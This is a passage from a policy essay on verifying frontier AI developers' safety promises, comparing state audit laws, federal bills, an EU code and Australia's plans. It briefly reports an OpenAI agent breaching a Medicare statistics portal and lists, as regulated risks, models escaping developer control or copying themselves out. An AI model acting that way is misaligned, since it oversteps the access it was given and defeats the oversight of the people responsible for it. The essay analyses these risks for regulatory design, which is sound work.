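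Supporters of this view can also say that publicity helps hold developers to their plans. The press covered Anthropic's rewrite the month it happened, and employees, customers and legislators could see what the company had given up. But publicity restrains a company only if it cares more about the reaction than about falling behind.

Competition is a harder problem for this view. A developer that pauses alone may lose its position while its rivals carry on, and the public may be no safer. Anthropic's new condition makes sense given that risk, and other developers could reason the same way. Each might be willing to pause if the others did, but a law that enforces each company's separate plan does nothing to bring about a joint pause. Such a law may even make things slightly worse, because a developer with a strict framework can break it in more ways than a rival with a loose one. How much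 this matters depends on whether fines of a few million dollars deter companies of this size.

Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models. They mainly hope the law will produce evidence for better laws. California's first official reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are due by January 2027, but they will contain only anonymized and aggregated data. Legislators may learn, for example, that there were four incidents without learning whether one developer had all of them, or what the developers involved had promised in their frameworks.

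DIGIT could use its existing powers to collect more useful evidence. For each model, it could require large developers to report the date of the biological test and the date staff first used the model. This would not force anyone to run the test, but a developer that had stopped testing would have to leave the first date blank or invent one.

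## The view that independent verifiers must check what developers report

Supporters of independent verification would require every large developer to let an outside auditor read its testing logs. An auditor with that access has a good chance of telling an invented date from a real one. The developer could still write its own safety plan. The state would only have to require that someone else confirm what the developer reports, so it would not need its own inspectors or the scientific knowledge to write a better plan.

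Independent audits suit a small office like New York's, because a specialist firm can employ biologists and security engineers and send them to several companies, while the developers pay for the work. Audits would also help an attorney general, who otherwise has little reason to suspect a breach until a whistleblower comes forward. A developer that runs its tests properly may welcome audits, because they would expose a competitor that only claims to do so.

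According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), audits make companies prove that their safety processes work as intended. But the company decides what its processes are intended to do, and a test of a model's biological capabilities can work as designed and still miss a dangerous skill. The value of an audit therefore depends heavily on what the law requires the auditor to look for.

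### What each scheme tells the verifier to judge

Illinois is the only state that requires large developers to undergo an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Large developers must register from January 2027, much as in New York, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until a year later.

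California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to hire one. Representative Jay Obernolte is sponsoring the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated 22 July. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill and shown it to lawmakers privately.

Of the four schemes, only the FRONTIER Act clearly requires a verifier to judge whether a developer's safety practices are good enough, and only for the largest companies. Illinois has the only mandatory audit that is already law, and its auditors mainly check whether developers keep their own promises.

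| | Illinois SB 315 (law) | California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Anthropic's draft (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a verifier? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, every year; the largest also need continuous assessment | Yes, periodically |
| Who can do the work? | A competent third party that the developer picks | Auditors on a state register, some with an extra state credential | A competent third party; for the largest developers, also a federally licensed one | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
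| What do they check against? | The act's duties, including the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law, and the company's internal safety standards | The developer's own framework; for the largest, also an acceptable level of risk | Danger from the developer and its models |
| Who pays? | The developer | Whoever orders the audit | The developer | The developer may pay |
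| Who sees the result? | The public and state officials, with redactions | The client, and possibly a court | The public, with redactions; officials can see full reports on the largest developers | The Commerce Department, if the danger is imminent |
| What can follow a bad finding? | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The report sets out remedies | A deadline to respond, fines, or an emergency suspension | A judge may halt the model |
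| Must they judge whether the practices are adequate? | No | No | Yes, for the largest developers | Unclear |

The Illinois auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include the developer's duty to follow its own framework. If the framework requires a biological test before staff use a model, the auditor can ask for the records and report that the test was late or missing. If the framework requires only that someone ask the model fifty textbook questions, the auditor checks whether that happened. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the act limits these to how the company ensures compliance, so they can't include a better biological test.

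The Illinois audit does involve some judgment of quality. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for carrying out the framework have real power. The auditor must also consider the act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the company asks its fifty questions and then announces that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. An auditor who knows biology could report that claim as misleading, but could not object if the company announced only that the model had refused to answer fifty textbook questions. The act therefore encourages developers to describe weak tests modestly, which is useful to readers, but it doesn't require them to run stronger tests.

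An Illinois auditor can see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including documents that the public sees only in redacted form. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The FRONTIER Act would add a right of access to staff and systems, which would matter if the logs were incomplete and only the engineers remembered when they first used the model.

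Illinois officials see less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and sends officials the same copy. If they ask for access to the report, the act again allows redactions. The developer first decides what it may redact. The audit provision doesn't require the developer to fix what the auditor found, though the attorney general can sue if the finding shows that the developer broke its framework.

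### California's credentials and the federal bills

Under California's AB 1405, nobody may sell a "covered AI audit" in the state from 2029 without registering, according to Mondaq. The audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and the report must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. This is close to what Illinois auditors do.

SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which must show the state that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways of measuring them. An IVO should therefore be able to recognize that fifty textbook questions make a poor test. But no developer has to hire an IVO, and the legal benefit of hiring one is small. In a lawsuit over harm from a developer's model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

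Governor Newsom may want to go further. His Executive Order N-9-26, signed nine days after the two laws, brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. It also gave a state agency until 16 November 2026 to advise on whether IVOs should verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether they should work on site at the companies. Making that verification compulsory would restore much of what SB 53 lost when legislators dropped its audits.

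The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years that spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need an annual audit against its own framework, as in Illinois. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, so developers would not choose all of their commitments themselves. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, both for released models and for models that only staff use.

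An IVO could therefore reject the fifty questions, and would then have to list the changes needed. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether that response was enough. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million for each day a company ignores steps like these. It would not automatically require the developer to make the changes, although the department's rules could. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

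The bill counts a developer's safeguards as "adequate" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits next year and that a pandemic it helped to cause would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of that pandemic at one in 10,000 expects a loss of $1 billion and passes the safeguards. Another who puts it at one in 100 expects a loss of $100 billion and fails them. Both may be honest and competent, and no existing data would settle which of them is right. Verifiers would rarely disagree this much about factual records, such as the dates in a testing log.

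Anthropic's draft seems to have evaluators look for dangers directly. According to Reuters, Politico reported in October 2026 that registered evaluators would periodically examine each developer and its models. They might find a risk that the developer's plan omitted. It is unclear from the published accounts whether they would also judge the plan. Anthropic based the draft on its earlier policy framework, which covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

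The evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found an "imminent enumerated risk". The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A biological test that is too weak would probably not meet that description, even though it might be why nobody had noticed the danger.

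Under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, and only the Commerce Department could ask the judge to do so. A judge would protect developers from a mistaken or politically motivated order. But the evaluator, the department and the court would all have to act before a model was halted, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an order from the Secretary would bind the company as soon as the company received it. Baker Botts adds that Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation. If Illinois's law were one of them, the public could lose its annual account of whether each developer had kept its promises.

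### Evaluators by invitation

Developers have also offered to admit outside evaluators without being legally required to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could notice within hours that staff had started using an untested model, while an annual auditor might discover it eleven months later. The speed matters because developers change their models often. An evaluator present when the company designed its biological test could also object before anyone relied on the result. Both depend on what the company lets evaluators see and publish, and a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. A legal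 requirement would make the arrangement much more reliable, which is presumably why Newsom's order asks about on-site IVOs.

At the end of September, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would face embarrassment but no penalty under it. A promise to have an auditor also leaves open whether the auditor will check the company's claims or judge its practices.

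### Private regulators with a public goal

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would give private firms a much larger role. Gillian Hadfield also proposed the national register of models, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which their plan would presumably regulate. They argue that governments lack the skill to turn a goal such as safety into technical tests and keep those tests current. Industry has more of that skill, but if it writes the standards, people whom voters can't remove decide how much risk the public should bear.

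They propose that a government set an outcome and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of them. That regulator would write detailed rules, monitor the developer and, with the government's authorisation, fine it. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, has no rules to apply except the act and the developer's framework.

Hadfield and Clark work through an example about biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which developers had to hire a licensed red-teaming firm. A group of experts would license firms whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model would not add to what terrorists could already do. At first the experts would decide case by case what counted as high confidence, and later they could add firmer requirements. A firm could hold licences in several countries, so a developer might satisfy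 several governments through one private regulator, even if those governments had different goals.

All the licensed firms would have to achieve the outcome the government sets, so Hadfield and Clark expect them to compete on cost and efficiency rather than by going easy on their clients. The FRONTIER Act borrows a good deal from this design. The Commerce Department would have to approve an IVO's metrics and methods before licensing it. But IVOs would recommend changes, whereas private regulators could order them.

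The design works best where officials can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, they can compare private regulators by the crash rates of the companies each one oversees. But they can't sensibly wait for biological attacks to happen, and they would learn very little about anyone's tests from several years without one. The government would have to judge the private regulators by their methods, which takes much the same expertise it lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical staff of their own.

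Hadfield and Clark also expect oversight to become easier because officials would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That could greatly reduce the work of overseeing firms that use AI in hiring or banking. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a government might oversee as many verifiers as developers. The remaining benefit would be the verifiers' expertise, which is still a good reason to use them, though the case is weaker than in other industries.

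### When the developer picks and pays the verifier

Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer to tie the fee to the audit's result. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on fees, according to Reuters. These rules prevent the crudest kind of pressure, but an auditor paid a fixed fee this year may still hope to be hired again next year. If there were five developers of equal size, an auditor that lost one as a client would lose access to a fifth of the market. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

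One fix would be for the state to choose the auditor and pay from a common fund. Illinois already requires large developers to each pay the state a share of the cost of running the act. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state's emergency management agency assign the auditors. Developers might reasonably worry that an assigned auditor works for a competitor or can't keep secrets, and the agency could let them object on those grounds.

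Under the present act, a developer that dislikes one auditor's report can hire someone else the following year. This matters less for the simplest questions. A lenient auditor can fail to ask for a log, but can't easily defend a claim that a test dated 3 March was done before staff began using the model in February. It matters much more when the verifier must estimate the chance of a pandemic, because a developer could choose the firm whose honest estimates were lowest. Asking verifiers to judge adequacy closes the largest gap in the Illinois audit, but it also makes their independence harder to protect.

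Hadfield and Clark take this danger seriously and cite two earlier failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration lacked the money to oversee the work it had delegated to the company, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported. Hadfield and Clark conclude that private checking needs a regulator with enough money and a credible threat to revoke licences. They add that competitors would have a commercial reason to expose a firm that cheated.

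The FRONTIER Act contains several safeguards of this kind. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing IVOs' funding sources. It could also order a further assessment at any time to check whether someone could reproduce an IVO's findings. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. An IVO would therefore risk its business by passing every model and gain some protection by reporting problems.

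The bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity looks uncomfortably like the protection that credit-rating agencies enjoyed. There is a case for it, since a single claim could bankrupt a small firm and few would enter the business without some limit on liability. But it would leave the licence as the main check on bad work, which would depend on the Commerce Department having the experts to recognise a poor assessment and being willing to act on it.

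### Who checks the verifier's own claims

California's register of auditors has the same weakness as a register of developers. To join, an auditor submits its name, contact details and certifications, the laws it audits under, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure. According to Mondaq, state officials can investigate alleged violations and remove an auditor from the register. But if they only check that applications are complete, they will learn only what auditors say they can do. For example, a firm could file an impressive procedure for testing biological risks without employing a biologist.

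Besides collecting forms, AB 1405 sets rules for auditors. They may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if an interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the same subject at the company within the past 12 months. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so that an investigator could later reconstruct a bad audit. These rules mostly protect independence, though, and an independent auditor can still be incompetent. Licensed accountants satisfy some of the requirements automatically, and although they may know a lot about evidence, they may know very little about pathogens.

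Illinois does not register auditors. Its act requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but no official confirms this before the audit begins. The attorney general could later argue that an audit by an unqualified firm did not count. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The FRONTIER Act makes more allowance for a possible shortage of firms. Its adequacy assessments would start only a year after the department had licensed an IVO with room for a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether the market had enough independent firms.

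The credential under SB 813 could establish competence better than the register does, because applicants have to demonstrate their expertise to the state. The agency must publish its criteria by May 2027. If applicants can meet them mainly with résumés and written methods, an IVO will have proved little more than a registered auditor has. A practical test would be more convincing. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could check a private regulator of drones by trying to break into the systems the regulator oversees. For biological risks, the agency could give each applicant a model with a dangerous skill that ordinary questions don't reveal, and credential only those that found it. To set such a test, California would need a few people who understand biological risks and AI models at least as well as the applicants do.

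## The view that government must set minimum safety standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which complained in 2025 that nobody would routinely check compliance with SB 53, also thinks that checking compliance is not enough. If a company writes its own safety rules, even a perfect audit can show only that it followed those rules. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would let each large developer keep writing and publishing its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would set a minimum that every framework had to meet.

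An Illinois auditor has to accept a test of fifty textbook biology questions if the developer's framework requires no more. Under the blueprint, a federal examiner could reject the framework itself, and the developer would have to adopt a better test even though it had never promised one.

A shared minimum would also ease the problem that led Anthropic to retreat from its pledge to pause, because pausing puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if the law makes its competitors pause too.

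ARI also claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If that is right, published standards would at least let developers know in advance what the government wanted.

### A minimum that can only rise

The blueprint covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The state laws use revenue rather than training spending, so their heaviest duties don't apply to a company that spends billions on training but has little revenue. ARI expects the computing threshold to become less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. The regulator would review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on models' capabilities, with help from the Center for AI Standards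 and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

Each framework would have to deal with five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- hacking
- AI systems that automate AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- models that act against their developers' wishes or escape their control

For each risk on the list, the developer would explain how it tests for it and why those tests are sufficient, which results trigger a response, and when it would notify federal authorities. These duties would apply to models that only staff use as well as to released ones. Regulators could add a risk to the list, but only Congress could remove one.

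The regulator would update its standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' published commitments, CAISI's analysis, independent research and its examiners' findings. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of all developers. Some companies might therefore hesitate to try an expensive safeguard in public, though they would also know their competitors might soon have to pay for it too.

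ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if research justified it, but never in a way that reduced the public's margin of safety. Somebody would have to measure that margin. Suppose the standard requires 500 written questions about biology, and researchers later find that 20 practical laboratory tasks reveal more. Swapping one test for the other would probably be an improvement, but the regulator would have to show that the public would be at least as safe afterwards, and a developer that preferred the old test could dispute this.

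For dangers that the standards don't anticipate, senior officials named in the law could order a developer to stop developing, using or releasing a model, or to recall it. The order would take effect immediately and expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

A less prominent part of ARI's blueprint, which could matter more, would halt development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. ARI doesn't specify who can start a dispute. If an examiner's objection is enough, the examiner can stop a model for months without the evidence that an emergency order requires. This would bring the scheme close to requiring prior permission, and Congress would need to decide whether it wanted that.

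The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part beforehand. This fits awkwardly with a minimum that the regulator can only raise, because Congress could abolish it by not renewing the law. An expiry date may still make the law easier to pass, and state laws would provide some protection if it lapsed. The blueprint lets states go further than the federal rules, and it lets a developer satisfy a state rule by following the federal one only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well.

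### Government examiners first

At first, ARI would have government examiners check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether that framework meets the federal minimum, because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers. It would eventually let private verifiers help with the first check but would always keep the second for government.

One federal team would test the models, which can reveal that a model passed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing. Another would examine how each company works, like the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks. By inspecting records, this second team could catch failures that testing would miss, such as a developer never running its own test.

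Private verifiers would join only in areas where officials had certified that enough qualified firms existed. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also deny verifiers immunity once the public depended mainly on their work, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect them from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

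Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also sees a good case for government examiners. Her *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) annotates a plan of the same name that OpenAI published in June. She points out that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might start sooner, and the companies they examined would not be paying them.

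Finding the staff would be harder. A House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan thinks expert salaries, rather than computing power, would be the main constraint at that level. Most people with the right experience have worked at a frontier developer, so she considers some movement between the companies and the regulator almost unavoidable. ARI would restrict such movement and rotate the examination teams. But if the restrictions are too strict, the regulator may struggle to hire anyone who can recognise a bad test.

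ARI also worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that standards on a fixed cycle fall behind. Developers would therefore report every three months how much of their computing power went to research that AI systems did autonomously, and how much of the output a person had examined. They would report a major change within four business days. No developer would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure, which partly avoids the bad incentive in Hadfield's register, where a company could lose customers by reporting honestly. But the same disclosure could show that the developer had crossed one of its own thresholds and had to stop.

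### Europe's minimum without a licence

The European Union already imposes binding safety duties without requiring a licence. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but can release it without waiting for approval. The AI Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

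Those duties are broad, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff published by the evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it complies adequately, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about what it is doing.

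The chapter sets fairly demanding requirements for tests. Evaluators should have enough time, staff and computing power, and their access may include a version of the model with most of its refusals removed. Testing that version could expose the weakness in the fifty textbook questions, since a refusal would no longer hide what the model knows. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators for a new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

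The wording leaves developers some discretion. Kodama and Chen describe 20 business days of access before release as a recommendation, and evaluators receive the deeper forms of access "as appropriate". An official who thinks a company gave its evaluators too little access would have to argue that more was appropriate in that case.

The Code lets each signatory set its own security goal, subject to a fixed minimum. Signatories choose which attackers to defend against, but they must cover insiders, including employees, and outsiders who do not work for a state. A model that tries to copy itself out of the company counts as an insider. A developer may also choose to defend against foreign intelligence services.

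Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. California and New York don't require reports of breaches that hurt nobody. The other EU deadlines are two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and its final report must explain the root cause.

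The Commission has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, but it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 200 times New York's limit for a repeat violation.

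By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how readily it will use them or how developers will respond. For now, the European model's main strength is the authority the law grants. The Commission can ask for a testing log or test the model without waiting for a whistleblower, and New York's act does not expressly give its new office that authority.

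### Australia's plan

Australia decided to legislate after an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, in June 2026. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the company says it learned of the breach only in August, and its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government heard about the breach in September. Because nobody was hurt, a definition of a reportable incident like California's might not have covered it.

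*AI in Australia's interests*, a release from Prime Minister Albanese and two other members of his government, Ayres and Charlton, promised national standards for AI. The government then said on 10 November that it would use those standards to impose compulsory safety duties on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated rules as the technology changes.

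A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the country's AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new criminal offence. The offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

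The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 and has not yet said which companies or models the law will cover, when the duties will begin or how large the penalties will be. It is also unclear whether the requirement to "identify and manage serious risks" means that the regulator will set a minimum standard, or only that each company must publish a framework describing its approach, as in California.

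Piper Alderman notes that the announcement sets no limits on how officials may use the information in an incident report. A company that fears its report will be used as evidence in a prosecution may interpret "incident" narrowly. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

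### Four ways to write a standard

A legislature that wants a minimum safety standard must decide what form it should take. It can require a specific practice or a specific result, state a general principle, or make the developer argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers call this argument a safety case. Laws often combine these forms, but each can fail in a different way.

| Form | Existing or proposed example | How a developer could comply and still be unsafe |
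|---|---|---|
| Required practice | The EU Code's outside evaluators for new models | The evaluators use a weak test |
| Required result | Hadfield and Clark's goal that a model add nothing to what terrorists can already do | The result that officials measure is a poor guide to the real danger |
| General principle | The "reasonable steps" in Australia's suggested offence | Steps that looked reasonable turn out to be too few |
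| Safety case | OpenAI's proposal that developers explain why any remaining risks are appropriately managed | The argument depends on a false assumption that nobody notices |

Safety standards that require a practice are the easiest for officials to check, because the practice leaves records. Standards that require a result seem better, since they address the danger itself and let the company choose its methods, but the result can be very hard to measure.

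Suppose 100 novices use a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and 100 others use only internet searches. Twelve people succeed with the model and ten without it. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so the model may have given no help or may have doubled the success rate.

Whether the model passes then depends on the wording of the standard. It passes if the regulator must prove that the model helps novices. But if the developer must prove that the model raises the success rate by no more than five points, the same trial is too small. The developer would need more than 800 people in each group, assuming the success rates stayed the same.

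In a safety case, the developer carries that burden. For the biological example, it might claim that its staff can use a new model without giving anyone meaningful help with a pathogen. It would support this with tests on a version that does not refuse requests, limits on which employees can use that version, and monitoring that would detect misuse. An official could then challenge each step. If the monitoring covered only office hours, for example, the argument would be incomplete, and the company would have to fix it or change its plans.

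*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific such requirements should be. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while an order to test for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol is a rule. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would work best. Most requirements fall between the two, and a regulator can make one duty specific while leaving another broad.

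Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles, include a few rules where possible, and move towards rules over time. They also say that regulators and outside parties must oversee developers closely from the start, and that governments urgently need to hire people to do this. California and New York have adopted the flexible, principles-based part of this advice but not the close oversight.

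The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. It also assumes that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. It assumes that regulators have little expertise or information, though they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, it assumes that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept that people who reject these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

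The claim that regulators are better at judging tests than at designing them is plausible, and probably the most important one here. An official who can't design a good biological test may still know enough to ask why the company left the model's refusals in place during testing. This makes safety cases attractive to a new regulator. But a skilled company can write a persuasive argument around a weak test, and an official who can't find the flaw may feel obliged to accept it.

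### The objection that nobody agrees on the tests

Khan argues that OpenAI's plan would require the government to measure risks that nobody has an agreed way to measure. The problem is worst for a model's potential to escape control and its ability to accelerate AI development, but she also finds no agreed methods for measuring the risks from hacking or from biological and other weapons. Under the plan, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies it will measure. Until then, a duty to monitor these risks can't really bind anyone.

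The objection also applies to ARI's blueprint, which covers much the same risks. Gillian Hadfield calls the government's lack of relevant knowledge a "technical deficit", and a regulator with that deficit may borrow its standards from industry. Khan warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry would in effect be industry's own regime, with the credibility of a government agency. That could be worse than no official standard, because the public might trust a test that developers had chosen to suit themselves.

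ARI replies that developers should contribute to the standards without writing them. Khan suggests that the agency could maintain that division by publishing its methods, having independent researchers validate them and keeping the final say over the text. These measures would let outsiders see where a standard came from, though they wouldn't fill gaps in what is known.

Another difficulty is that federal agencies can be slow to revise binding rules, since they normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for the change. Khan defends this process because it helps prevent industry from capturing the agency and lets companies plan ahead. But tests for AI models can become obsolete within a generation, and a revision that takes 18 months might arrive two generations late.

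Supporters of standards have a good answer to part of this objection. Developers already make decisions using these immature tests. A company that lets its staff use a model after asking it fifty questions has decided that fifty questions are enough. The weakness of the science makes such decisions uncertain whoever makes them, so it does little to show that the company should make them alone.

However, a company can correct its own mistake much faster than a government can, and a bad official test would affect every developer at once. If five companies use different tests, one may find a danger that the others missed, but all five may miss it if the law makes them use the same flawed test. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting a common minimum test and requiring each developer to add one of its own.

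### Minimums that need no settled science

A legislature could set some requirements before better tests exist. It could require developers to test a model before staff use it, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, even if it doesn't yet know how likely a model is to cause a pandemic.

A rule about timing is the easiest to enforce, because an examiner only has to compare two dates in the company's records. The law would also make binding a promise that the company could otherwise withdraw. But the company could satisfy this rule with its fifty textbook questions, so the law needs to describe the test at least roughly.

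A minimum standard for testing a model's biological risks could require that the testers have biological training and access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and that outsiders can examine the results. These rules would exclude some very poor tests without requiring agreement on the best one, though competent biologists could still miss a danger.

Security is a better candidate for firm rules, because specialists have long experience of protecting valuable data and can test a company's defences by trying to break in. The EU Code shows that a legal minimum can specify which attackers a company must withstand without prescribing every security measure. Specialists have less experience of stopping a capable model from helping an attacker or copying itself, and few would claim to know how to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

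Incident reporting rules need a careful definition of an incident. In 2022 Congress passed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Legislators writing AI rules could avoid some of this trouble by listing observable events, such as an outsider copying a model's weights or an AI agent entering someone else's computer without permission. The phrase "dangerous model behaviour" in OpenAI's plan would cause far more argument.

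A duty to report an incident also has no effect until someone notices the incident. If OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach is right, even a 24-hour deadline would not have started until August, two months after the agent got in. A useful minimum standard would therefore require developers to monitor what their agents do. That monitoring would still not cover models whose weights a developer has published, because, as Khan points out, the developer can no longer see what happens to them.

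These minimums would prevent a company from skipping a test, storing its model carelessly or keeping quiet about a known breach. They would not settle what should happen when a proper test gives an alarming or ambiguous result, such as the 12 successes against ten.

A regulator could narrow this gap by requiring each developer to state in advance which test result would make it stop, and by rejecting any framework that named none. Neither step requires settled science. But a developer could choose a result so extreme that no model was ever likely to reach it, and the regulator would need some knowledge of biology to reject that framework.

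## The view that developers need permission before they train or release a model

If a biological test on a new model gives an ambiguous result, a developer that needs a licence must wait until the regulator is satisfied. People who favour licensing support this delay because some of the harms they worry about would be irreversible.

American drug law moved toward requiring permission before sale after a disaster in 1937. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes how the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a new liquid form of a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic, and it contained a lethal chemical used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug, but more than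 100 people died. In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

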